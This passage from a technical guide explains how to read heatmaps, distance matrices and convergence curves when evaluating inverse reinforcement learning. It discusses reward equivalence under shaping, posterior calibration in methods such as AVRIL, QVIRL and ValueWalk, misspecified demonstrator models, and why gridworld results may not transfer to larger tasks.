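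A *joint histogram* distinguishes these cases. Each axis shows one cell's reward, and the colours show how many samples have each combination. Bajgar and colleagues plot one for every pair of cells. The goal's reward is negative only in samples where other cells also have negative rewards. In nearly all samples, the unsafe cell has a lower reward than the two cells below it, which explains why the demonstrator goes around it. Nine cells make 36 pairs, but Cliffworld's 28 cells would make 378, so researchers have to choose which pairs to show in larger worlds.

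More data may not eliminate the spread. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the posterior from its kernel density method narrows to the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, but samples within that set can still differ in individual cells. Canonicalising every sample before calculating the mean and standard deviation removes the differences due to shaping.

Histograms can also have misleading scales. Bajgar and colleagues show results from AVRIL, a faster method, next to their own, on reward axes about four times narrower. A reader who compared widths by eye would miss how much more certain AVRIL is, and its certainty is misplaced, because it gives the true rewards of the goal and the unsafe cell almost no probability. (The caption warns readers about the axes.)

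### Cells the demonstrator never visited

AVRIL also gives the unsafe cell about the same reward as most other cells. The demonstrator never enters that cell, and AVRIL doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it has no basis for changing that cell's reward. ValueWalk uses them and can infer the penalty from the demonstrator's detour. The data may therefore constrain an unvisited cell's reward well or not at all, and the cell's colour alone doesn't show which.

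If the data contain no information about a cell, its reward keeps the prior distribution, which in this experiment had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A heatmap of the mean would give such a cell the same colour as a harmless one. A heatmap of the mean minus two standard deviations would show −20, which makes the uncertainty easy to see.

A neural network produces a value for every cell, even where it has seen no relevant data. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) recommend adding states from other behaviour to the expert's data, because knowing the uncertainty is especially useful where the expert never went. Without such data, the colours there mostly reflect how the network happens to extrapolate.

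### Many rewards in one picture

A *distance matrix* has a row and a column for each reward, and the colour of each entry shows the distance between two of them. Gleave and colleagues use such matrices to compare hand-written rewards. The EPIC distances for the two-cell world are:

| | True | Shaped | Cycling | Stay-put | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1 |
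| Cycling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Stay-put | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Negated | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0 |

The cycling reward makes the agent switch cells at every step, while the stay-put reward makes it never switch. The matrix shows that the two rewards are about equally far from the true reward but almost exact opposites of each other.

A matrix can be useful even without a true reward because it shows clusters of similar rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods have arrived at a similar answer. This is reasonable only if the methods don't share a mistake, such as the same wrong model of the demonstrator.

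In another kind of heatmap, each point represents a whole candidate reward, and its colour shows how well that reward explains the demonstrations. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) includes such maps, along with maps of the uncertainty at each point. Several separate regions of good fit indicate that different rewards explain the demonstrations well, which averaging the rewards would hide.

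For the two-cell world, the axes could be the two departure costs. The true and shaped rewards would then both be at (1, 1), and the cycling reward at (0.1, −0.9). With more than two or three parameters, the researcher has to choose which ones to plot.

### When there is no grid to colour

Some rewards take an image, such as a video game frame, as input. For these, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, by Michaud, Gleave and Russell, uses heatmaps of the image itself. A *saliency map* shows how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each pixel. An *occlusion map* shows how much the reward changes when the researcher blurs each region in turn.

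The researchers tried saliency maps on CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld in which a goal block appears in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 if the agent moves onto a block that was visible in the previous image. The map showed that the learned reward depended mainly on the new image. They guessed that the learned reward was 1 whenever the new image contained no visible goal block.

The saliency map suggested this guess but could not confirm it, so they tested it on images they had made by hand. When they removed the goal, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the reward was close to 0, although the agent had just reached the first.

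In the Atari game Seaquest, the occlusion map highlighted the score display. In Breakout it highlighted the ball instead, because the score changes one step too late to help predict the reward. The researchers recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games.

These maps show what a reward depends on, but they don't predict behaviour well. Hiding the score made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on it earned 540, or 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned with the score hidden. With the score visible, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 712, only 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned.

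Another option is to plot the reward over time, as Jenner and Gleave do for expert episodes in mountain car, a task with continuous positions and speeds. Their search for a simple equivalent made the learned rewards easier to read here too, though some noise remained. A plot along an expert's route doesn't show the reward on other routes, so it would not reveal an error like the one in Mirage.

### How to draw an informative heatmap

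When the true reward is known and the grid is small, a researcher can avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Use wedges and circles if either reward depends on the move.
2. Canonicalise both rewards in the same way and divide each by its length. If the dynamics are fixed, use a method that ignores impossible steps.
3. Use one colour scale for all panels, with zero in the middle.
4. Include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control. Its panel should match the true reward's panel exactly.
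5. Mark the optimal actions for each reward.
6. Hatch the cells and moves that are missing from the data.
7. For a distribution, add a few randomly chosen samples to the mean and standard deviation, counting repeated samples as often as they occur. Draw joint histograms for cells whose rewards could compensate for each other.
8. Put the regret and a reward distance in the caption, so that readers don't have to judge similarity by eye.

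## Reading convergence curves

A convergence curve plots a measure of progress against computation or data. When the curve goes flat, researchers say that the method has converged, but they may mean any of three things:

- *The algorithm has settled.* More iterations of the optimiser, or more draws from the sampler, no longer change the result for the current data.
- *The estimate has settled.* More demonstrations or comparisons no longer change the inferred reward.
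- *The estimate has reached the true reward*, or a reward equivalent to it.

An algorithm can settle on ten demonstrations that contain little information, and an estimate can settle on a wrong reward however much data arrives.

### How much of the reward the data can fix

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-cell world is the Boltzmann one with α = 1, and the method knows α. Unlimited data from cell A reveal exactly one number, the 73% probability of going to B. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. Since α is 1, they equal the gap between the two Q\* values in A, which is the cost of staying there once. Cell B reveals the cost of leaving B once in the same way. The data therefore fix two equations:

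- 0.1·AB + 0.9·BB − AA = 1
- 1.9·BB − 0.9·AB − BA = 1

Two equations in four unknowns leave two dimensions free. Every solution is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, where Φ(A) and Φ(B) can take any value. If α were unknown, the scale of the reward would be free too.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues point out that rewards and Q\* values correspond one to one, and that adding a constant to the Q\* values leaves the probability of the demonstrations unchanged. This constant can differ from state to state, so each state contributes one free number. For example, lowering both Q\* values in cell B by 10 turns the true reward into the shaped one. The same count works in larger problems. An 8-by-8 grid with five actions has 320 state-action rewards, and the choices fix 256 dimensions and leave 64 free, one per state.

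Assumptions about the form of the reward can reduce this number. If each of the 64 cells has a single reward, whatever the action, the choices usually fix all but one dimension. The remaining uncertainty is whether the goal is good or its surroundings are bad.

The prior settles whatever the data leave free. Suppose a Bayesian method gives the four rewards independent normal priors with the same mean and standard deviation, and returns the posterior mean. With unlimited data, it returns:

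| Prior mean | Estimate (AA, AB, BA, BB) | L2 distance from true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.52, 0.03, −0.03, 0.52) | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (−0.02, 0.53, 0.47, 1.02) | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | (9.48, 10.03, 9.97, 10.52) | 19.01 | 0 |

All three estimates are equivalent to the true reward, but a curve of raw distance would level off at one of these values, and more demonstrations would never lower it.

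Regret can reach zero long before the estimate settles, because the best policy depends only on the signs of the two costs. If the estimate follows the majority choice in each cell, nine recorded choices per cell give an 87% chance that both signs are right. At that point, the standard error of each estimated cost is still about 0.75. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,000 choices per cell.

A guarantee that raw error will shrink therefore needs an assumption about the part that the data don't determine. For agents that converge to Boltzmann choices, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate each action's value as the logarithm of its observed frequency minus the average logarithm over all actions. This gives the differences between the actions' values but not their overall level, so the theorem assumes that the true and estimated values have the same total in each state. The error bound also grows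 as the rarest action becomes less frequent.

An agent that only learns to act well may reveal even less. The same paper's proof of impossibility uses an agent that always takes the first action. With two actions, this choice is optimal under both the rewards (0.5, 0.5) and the rewards (1, 0). Copying the agent therefore gives zero regret in either case, but any estimate of the rewards is at least 0.35 away from one of the two, however long the agent continues.

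### Checking that the algorithm has settled

For an optimiser, the usual curve plots cross-entropy loss on the demonstrator's choices against iterations. In the two-cell example, assigning each choice a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. No reward can get the loss below 0.58 on fresh data, because the demonstrator's choices are partly random. A curve that falls by only 0.11 may therefore have reached the lowest achievable loss.

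All shaped versions of a reward have the same loss, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of the reward that comes from shaping. When every reward starts at 10, it ends at the values in the bottom row of the table above. Runs that end with the same loss but different raw rewards may all have converged, which a researcher can check by canonicalising the rewards and comparing them. If the losses differ, at least one run has stopped too early or in a poor local optimum.

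A Markov chain should keep moving after it has settled. What must stop changing is the distribution of its draws. In the free directions, the draws should spread as widely as the prior, yet a chain can have a steady likelihood while it has barely moved in those directions. The standard check is to start several chains far apart and calculate

R̂ = √((W + V) / W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chains' means. (This is the version for long chains.) If two chains each have a variance of 1 but their means are 0 and 4, V is 8 and R̂ is 3. Researchers usually want a value below about 1.01. It is worth calculating R̂ for the raw rewards and for the departure costs separately. If only the raw rewards fail, the policy may still be reliable, but a heatmap of the posterior won't be.

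The number of draws can also overstate how much information they contain. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, n draws are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 53. Keeping only every second draw makes the remaining ones less correlated, but it adds no information.

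### What the axes can establish

A curve plotted against iterations or draws is computed from a fixed data set, so it can show only that the algorithm has settled. A curve plotted against the number of demonstrations can show that more data of the same kind would change little. If the method chooses its own queries, a flat curve may also mean that it keeps choosing uninformative ones.

| Vertical axis | What a good value establishes | What it can miss |
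|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of held-out choices | The model predicts the demonstrator | A wrong reward that predicts equally well |
| Posterior entropy | The method has become more certain | Whether it is certain of the right thing |
| Raw distance | Equal numbers, if it reaches zero | Equivalence, if it levels off above zero |
| EPIC or STARC distance | A similar ordering of policies | Errors outside the coverage distribution or the tested dynamics |
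| Regret | Good behaviour in this environment | Errors in the rest of the reward |

Entropy needs the most care because it measures the posterior's overall spread, which can keep shrinking forever while half of the reward remains unknown. In the two-cell example, each time the data quadruple, the posterior's standard deviation roughly halves in the two directions that the data fix. This lowers the entropy by about 2 ln 2, or 1.39, but the spread never changes in the other two directions, which the data don't constrain.

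The meaning of an entropy curve also depends on which variable the entropy describes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three actions. The agent knows that one has a return of 0, but not which of the other two has a return of +50 and which has −100. It picks the safe action, so its regret is certain to be 50. The entropy of the regret is therefore zero, although the agent is making a large mistake.

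Regret curves need reference lines for a random policy and for the demonstrator. The Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 1 earns 7.31 from cell A, so its regret is 2.69. A learned policy with a regret of 2 is therefore better than the demonstrator, which a reader couldn't tell from the curve alone. A line for a policy based only on the prior is useful too, because a method that finishes above it has produced a worse policy than it would have without any data.

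### Entropy and regret in two active-learning studies

Two gridworld studies plot entropy alongside performance. Both are about *active IRL*, in which the method chooses the state where the next demonstration starts. The earlier one, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), used a 6-by-6 grid with three unknown rewards and a 7-by-7 grid with an unknown reward in every cell. It averaged its results over 10 random reward assignments on the smaller grid and 16 on the larger.

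Its method starts each demonstration where the expected information gain about the reward is highest. On both grids, this lowered the entropy further than random queries and the earlier query rules did, and produced better policies.

Changing the horizontal axis from queries to recorded actions reversed one comparison. Whole trajectories were more useful than single actions for the same number of queries, but a trajectory contained 8.8 actions on average, and single-action queries did better for the same number of recorded actions. Which axis is fairer depends on whether the demonstrator spends more time starting demonstrations or choosing each action.

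One earlier rule, which queries the states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict, failed entirely on the 6-by-6 grid. The grid has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, so all actions there are equally good and the demonstrator picks among them at random. The rule therefore queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Its estimate stopped changing, even though a demonstration from almost any other state would have changed it.

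The 2025 study that introduced the three-action example ran 16 random instances on each of three grids. On an 8-by-8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, entropy and regret mostly fell together. The rule that fails on the jail made little further progress on this grid after about 50 queries, because it kept returning to cells with several similarly good actions.

On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting cells, the method with the lowest regret chose queries for their information about mistakes the learned policy might make, weighted by how often the policy would visit each cell. It reached zero true regret by query 50. Choosing queries for information about the reward itself did well on entropy but left more regret.

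Each query on this grid returned one of five actions, which carries at most 2.3 bits of information. Fifty queries therefore provided at most 116 bits about 100 unknown rewards, or just over one bit per reward. The method had learned which way to go from the two starting cells, but it can't have learned most of the rewards with any precision.

Bajgar and colleagues also plot *posterior regret*, the policy's regret under rewards drawn from the method's own posterior. It is useful in practice because it doesn't require the true reward. By query 50, the posterior put at least 90% probability on regret below 0.1, and the true regret was zero. If posterior regret had fallen while true regret stayed high, the method would have been overconfident.

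The paper also proves an upper limit on the expected number of queries that the rule, without the weighting by visits, needs to reach such a guarantee. With the settings of the 10-by-10 grid, the formula gives about 9 trillion queries. The paper doesn't claim that this limit is tight, but it is useful because it proves that the rule can't get stuck forever on uninformative states.

Three details affect how to read the plots:

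- The researchers divided the regret on each grid by the average regret of all the methods over the first 32 steps. This stops grids with large rewards from dominating, but adding one very bad method to the comparison would lower every other curve.
- The entropy on the 10-by-10 grid is an approximation. The usual estimator works badly in 100 dimensions, so the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the draws. They had 500 draws to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances.
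- The sampler started afresh after every query. Some of the movement between neighbouring points may therefore be sampling noise.

The shaded bands show one standard error over the 16 instances, so a 95% interval would be a little more than twice as wide. When all 16 instances succeed, the standard error is zero, but a method that fails on 17% of grids would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. Plotting each instance as a thin line would distinguish 15 instances at zero and one at 10 from 16 instances at 0.63, which have the same mean.

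### A posterior that is too narrow

Posterior entropy is informative only if the posterior is accurate. A variational method fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, which is faster but may distort the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues tested the accuracy of the posterior from QVIRL, a 2026 variational method, on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. As a reference, they drew 5,000 samples per grid with ValueWalk, their slower sampling method. They also applied QVIRL to larger tasks, including two Atari games.

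A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it for 89% of cells and QVIRL's for 90%, but those of AVRIL, an older variational method, for only 52%. Policies based on AVRIL's average reward scored −22 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. QVIRL's policies scored 71 and ValueWalk's 75.

AVRIL has a setting that controls how tightly its rewards must agree with its estimated action values. If the setting is too low, the posterior stays near the prior and the entropy hardly falls. If it is too high, the posterior shrinks almost to a single point, and the resulting drop in entropy could be mistaken for excellent progress. The researchers chose the setting that brought AVRIL closest to the sampled posterior on ten separate grids, which gave AVRIL an advantage in the comparison.

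Overconfidence also affects which data a method collects. When each method chose its own queries, QVIRL's curve nearly matched ValueWalk's over 30 queries, while AVRIL's stopped improving after 10. AVRIL's uncertainty probably no longer reflected which parts of the reward the data left unclear, so it couldn't identify useful queries. Running AVRIL on ValueWalk's queries would test this explanation.

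### When an estimator reports its own convergence

Many programs report whether they have converged, usually by checking that the objective or parameters have almost stopped changing. *Gridworld navigation*, a page in the documentation of the econirl software library, compares this report with accuracy on an 8-by-8 grid. In each of three runs, 500 simulated agents walked for 20 steps from the top left corner towards a goal in the bottom right. The last column of the table gives the total variation between the estimated and true choice probabilities, so lower is better.

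| Estimator | Runs that reported convergence | Distance from true choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| NFXP | 3 of 3 | 0.0004 |
| CCP | 3 of 3 | 0.0081 |
| GLADIUS | 3 of 3 | 0.2208 |
| MCE-IRL | 0 of 3 | 0.3632 |
| Neural MCE-IRL | 3 of 3 | 0.3986 |
| AIRL | 0 of 3 | 0.6152 |

Neural MCE-IRL, a neural-network version of maximum causal entropy IRL, reported convergence every time but matched the agents' behaviour poorly. Ordinary MCE-IRL never reported convergence but matched it slightly better. Reported convergence was therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

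The averages may hide large differences between runs. One of the three MCE-IRL runs collapsed, yet the three distances add up to only 1.09. If the collapsed run's distance was close to 1, the other two runs were nearly perfect. Even three successful runs would be weak evidence that an estimator is reliable, since one that fails 63% of the time would still succeed in all three runs in 5% of such studies.

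All the agents started in the same corner, so cells far from the usual routes have little or no data. If the distance weights all cells equally, those cells could account for much of the poor results. A second score, weighted by how often the agents visit each cell, would separate errors on the usual routes from errors elsewhere.

econirl reports no accuracy for the reward's three weights, on the grounds that choices can't identify them separately. It argues that the step penalty and the penalty for distance from the goal are the same for every action in a cell, so they cancel out of the choice probabilities. This is true of the immediate reward but not of the rewards that follow. In the two-cell world, a reward of 1 for starting a step in B, whatever the action, still makes going to B worth 0.9 more than going to A.

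The distance weight is still very hard to estimate on this grid because moving one cell closer to the goal reduces the penalty on each later step by only 0.00625, while reaching the goal earns 10.

### Converging on the wrong reward

The examples so far assume the method has the right model of the demonstrator. If the model is wrong, more data can make the estimate worse. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people who plan in biased ways. Some are short-sighted, some overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and some believe they control events that are random.

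Part of the study used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. The researchers calculated the exact posterior, so optimiser or sampler errors could not affect the results. They scored it by −log(posterior probability of the true reward), where lower is better. If all 64 candidates start equally likely, ignoring the data gives a score of ln 64, or 4.16.

When the method knew the demonstrator's bias, every type of bias but one had some setting that gave better reward inference than perfect rationality. In the driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. When the method wrongly treated a biased demonstrator as rational with some random errors, the result could be worse than keeping the prior.

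The two-cell world shows how this can happen. Shaping the true reward with Φ(B) = −2 gives the equivalent reward (0, −0.8, 2, 1.2). Suppose a demonstrator with this reward considers only the next reward and chooses with Boltzmann noise, with α = 1. Going to A gives 0.8 more immediate reward in both cells, so the demonstrator goes to A 69% of the time. A method that assumes far-sighted planning infers that both departure costs are −0.8. The resulting policy always goes to A and has a regret of 10.

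The usual curves would not reveal the mistake. The inferred reward predicts the 69% exactly, so the loss on held-out choices is as low as it can be, and the posterior keeps narrowing. If the correct reward and the best-fitting one start with equal probability, after 30 choices the odds are typically about 100,000 to 1 against the correct one.

The method may also assume the wrong set of options for the demonstrator, which is called *choice-set misspecification*. Suppose the way out of cell A is blocked, but the method assumes it is open. The demonstrator stays in A every time, so the method infers that staying there is better than going to B. If the way out later opens, an agent that starts in A and follows the inferred reward will never leave.

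In this case the curve gives at least one clue, which is that the estimated log-odds never settle. Each further stay makes them more negative. If we add one imaginary move to B to avoid dividing by zero, they are −4.6 after 100 stays and −9.2 after 10,000. But a demonstrator who simply has a strong preference for A would produce a similar curve.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind a method can tolerate. A method that assumes Boltzmann choices still infers a reward with the right optimal policy if the real demonstrator picks the best action most often in every state, whatever the exact form of the noise. In the two-cell world, the more frequent choice determines the sign of each inferred cost, and the signs determine the policy. The short-sighted demonstrator usually picks the worse action, so it doesn't meet this condition.

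They found much less tolerance for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1, 0, 1) again and the demonstrator uses a discount of 0.9, but the method assumes 0.99. The reward (0, −18.8, 20, 1.2) then predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly, 73% for B in both cells. An agent that trains on it with the correct discount always goes to A and has a regret of 10. (With the wrong discount of 0.99 it would go to B, so a regret test that repeats the method's mistake would miss the problem.)

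The true reward fits these data equally well, so the choice between the two depends on the prior. An assumed discount of 0.901 would allow the same reversal, but only with rewards in the thousands, which are very unlikely under a sensible prior. As with next-state redistribution, the theory describes the worst reward the data allow, and a method may well return a better one.

A test that uses the same model to generate the data and to infer the reward can't detect any of these problems. In both active-learning studies, the true rewards were drawn from the method's prior, and the demonstrator made Boltzmann choices with a noise level given to the method. Under those conditions, exact 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time by definition. ValueWalk's 89% coverage in the 2026 comparison is therefore good evidence that the sampler works, but not that the intervals would be as reliable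 for human demonstrators. NFXP's near-perfect score in the econirl study has the same limitation, because the simulated agents followed the model NFXP fits.

Real demonstrators make it hard to test an inference method's assumptions about them, because their true rewards are unknown and, as Chan and colleagues add, researchers can't choose their biases. In a simulation, researchers can make the demonstrators differ from the model the method assumes. They keep the inference method fixed, generate data from short-sighted demonstrators or ones with a different discount, and plot regret against the number of demonstrations for each type. If regret rises with more data, that is strong evidence that the method's model of the demonstrator is at fault. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, could beat assuming random errors, so a better model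 needn't be perfect.

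## Why results in gridworlds may not carry over

Most of the measures so far are easiest to calculate in a gridworld, where a researcher can list every state and find the best policy exactly. Few people need a reward for a gridworld, though. A good result there is interesting mainly as a step in an argument about larger tasks:

1. The method recovers the reward in the gridworld.
2. Whatever made it work there also holds in the larger task.
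3. Therefore the method will recover the reward in the larger task.

The experiment supports only the first statement. The claim about what carries over needs its own evidence, because a typical gridworld test provides conditions that a larger task may lack:

- *Exact planning.* A computer can find the best policy for any reward.
- *Known dynamics.* The method has the true transition probabilities.
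- *Full coverage.* The data, or at least the comparison of rewards, can include every state.
- *A reward class that contains the truth.* The recovered reward has a form that can represent the true one.
- *Weak optimisation pressure.* A small world has few places where the recovered reward can be wrongly high, so a policy that searches for high reward has few errors to find.

A method may lose some of these conditions and still work. Experiments have removed several of them.

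### Exact planning

To judge whether a reward explains some behaviour, a method has to compute how a demonstrator with that reward would act. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, needs the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths. A three-by-three grid with four actions has about a million ten-step action sequences from each cell, but dynamic programming finds the sum with only 360 small updates, one for each combination of cell, action and step. Yu and colleagues note that this works in small, discrete tasks, and that researchers estimate the sum from sampled paths in continuous ones.

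Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, measured how much approximate planning hurts reward inference within a gridworld. They wanted to learn how a demonstrator plans, including any biases, instead of assuming it. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. Once the network had learned to plan like the demonstrator, they used gradient descent to find the reward that would make it produce the demonstrator's behaviour.

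The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven rewarded or penalised squares. Six demonstrators planned in different ways. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and two misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed. Six more were noisy versions of these. The score is the true reward that an exact planner earns with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the paper's figures within each group gives:

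| How the method models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, designed for an optimal demonstrator | 95.8% | 48.1% |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network that learns the biases, with some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network that learns the biases, with no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% |

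Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where replacing the exact planner with a network based on the same assumption lowers the score by 9 percentage points, and learning the biases recovers almost none of that loss. But with noisy demonstrators, the exact planner does no better than the network, because both are based on a wrong model of the demonstrator, and learning the biases nearly doubles the score. Exact planning is therefore a large advantage only if the model of the demonstrator is roughly right.

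The network performed ten rounds of planning, but opposite corners of a 14-by-14 grid are at least 26 moves apart. If each round carries information about a reward one square further, some rewards were too far away to affect the network's plan. On a larger grid, more rewards would be too far away, while the exact planner would only need more time.

The researchers also moved the walls and tested how well each planner and its inferred reward predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of them, although its reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. A network that learned the planner and reward together from scratch predicted 72.4%, but its reward earned 2.6%. Errors in a planner and a reward can cancel out. For example, a planner that minimises a negated reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the original. So when a method also learns the planner,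 good predictions in a new environment are weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

### Known dynamics, and the measures that disappear

QVIRL, the variational method that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2026, did well on random 8-by-8 grids. They also applied it to Lunar Lander, a simulated car on a busy highway, and two Atari games, but had to change some parts of the method to do so.

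QVIRL first estimates the value of each action, then calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. In the gridworlds, it averages that value over all possible next states, using the known transition probabilities. In the larger tasks, it uses only the next state recorded in the data, which adds noise unless the environment is deterministic.

In the slippery-floor example with the shaped reward, choosing B succeeds 90% of the time, and the best value is 9 in cell A and −1 in cell B. An agent in A that chooses B earns an average reward of 9. From a single recorded step, the formula gives 9 − 0.9 × (−1) = 9.9 if the move succeeded and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 if the agent slipped. These estimates still average 9, so more data from the same state would correct the error. But in a large task the agent may never visit the same state twice, and the method then depends on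 similar states having similar rewards.

The priors also changed between environments. In the gridworlds, the researchers drew the true rewards from a normal distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. For Lunar Lander, they chose a prior whose spread roughly matched the size of the task's rewards. For Atari, they based the prior on a measure of image similarity that they adjusted by hand for each game. In the continuous tasks, they also had to set how much weight the prior gets relative to the data, whereas Bayes' theorem fixes this weight in the gridworlds. The accuracy of QVIRL's posterior in gridworlds is therefore only partial evidence that the posterior is accurate in the version that played Atari.

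The larger tasks also have fewer measures of success:

| Task | What the agent observes | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random 8-by-8 grids | Which of 64 cells it is in | How often intervals contain the true reward; distance from a sampled posterior; average and worst-case return |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | Return; likelihood of held-out actions |
| Highway | 25 numbers | Return; likelihood of held-out actions |
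| Pong and Space Invaders | Four images, 28,224 pixels in all | Return; likelihood of held-out actions |

In the larger tasks, QVIRL's posterior can't be compared with a sampled one because the sampling method, ValueWalk, can't handle them. The true reward is still available, since the simulator calculates it at every step. The evaluation could have reported how often QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward, or the EPIC distance between the true and inferred rewards. Even a perfect posterior might miss the 90% coverage target, because these rewards aren't drawn from the prior, but very low coverage would still be a warning sign.

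A high return doesn't establish that a method recovered the reward. On Pong, QVIRL's policy scored 19.7, but behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions and infers no reward, scored 19.1. QVIRL's own score doesn't establish this either, because an agent can choose the action with the highest estimated value without using the reward. Training a new policy on the inferred reward would be a more direct test.

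The log-likelihood of held-out actions can also be a poor guide to return. On Pong, the older method AVRIL had an average log-likelihood of −8.79, better than behaviour cloning's −14.81, but a return of −5.2. QVIRL had the best log-likelihood, −2.09, but it averages its predictions over its uncertainty, while the other methods used a single estimate. Since log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes, part of QVIRL's advantage may come from less confident predictions rather than a better reward.

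### Full coverage

EPIC's regret bound contains a constant K, which limits how much more often an optimal policy takes a step than the coverage distribution includes it. Suppose that this distribution is uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state. With S states and A actions, each combination has probability 1/(S²A). A policy with a fixed start in a deterministic grid takes its first step with certainty, so K = S²A:

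| Grid | States | K with four actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 9² × 4 = 324 |
| 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 10,000² × 4 = 400 million |

(The earlier value of 4 for the two-cell world counted only its four possible steps.)

Suppose each step that ends in one goal cell earns 1 and the discount is 0.9, so regret can't exceed 10. The root mean square of the reward is 1/3 in the small grid and 1/100 in the large one. The bound on regret is then about 17,000 times the EPIC distance in the small grid and 640 million times in the large one. The bound is only informative if it is below 10, which requires a distance below 0.0006 in the small grid and below 0.00000002 in the large one. Sampling error alone would be far greater than this.

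Restricting the coverage distribution to possible steps reduces K to 36 in the small grid and 40,000 in the large one, though the guarantee can fail when the steps used for canonicalisation come from a different distribution. A researcher could also concentrate the coverage distribution on the routes that the two optimal policies take. A route between opposite corners of the large grid has 198 moves, so if half of the distribution is spread evenly over each policy's route, K is about 400. But finding the route for the recovered reward requires training a policy on that reward, which EPIC was meant to avoid.

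The growth of K weakens the bound on regret, but it doesn't prove that regret is higher in large tasks. EPIC separated good rewards from bad ones in PointMaze, a continuous task to which the bound doesn't apply.

Stronger evidence that coverage affects the rewards themselves comes from Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*. They argue that maximum-entropy methods learn to give high reward to the states in the demonstrations and low reward everywhere else. This fits the data but says little about what to do in a new place. Their own method, BC-IRL, repeats three steps:

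1. Improve the policy a little on the current reward.
2. Compare the policy's actions with those in the demonstrations.
3. Change the reward so that the same policy update would have brought the actions closer.

The policy explores as it trains, so the reward has to provide useful guidance outside the demonstrations too.

They first tested the methods on a point that moves across a plane to a goal in the centre. There were four demonstrations of five steps, which together form an X. AIRL's reward was high along the X and low elsewhere, while BC-IRL's rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better:

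| Method | Policy trained during inference | New policy, original starting area | New policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning estimates the sum over paths that the exact method calculates. Its original policy was the best, but new policies trained on its reward were the worst. Estimation doesn't always lead to results this poor, since AIRL and f-IRL also avoid the exact calculation and trained good policies in the original area. The results come from three random seeds, and AIRL's standard error in the new area is 0.78, larger than its average.

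The main problem with AIRL's reward was that it was hard to learn from, not that it had the wrong goal. When Szot and colleagues trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy found the X and followed it to the centre, finishing at 0.08. An exact planner would find the centre immediately, so this reward could get a perfect score in a gridworld test with exact planning even though an agent learning by trial and error has difficulty learning from it.

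The next test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move its hand to a target. All 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward, with targets from larger cubes:

| Side of target cube | Share of volume covered by the demonstrations | Success with BC-IRL's reward | Success with AIRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
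| 0.20 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.25 m | 51% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.40 m | 12.5% | 100% | 94% |
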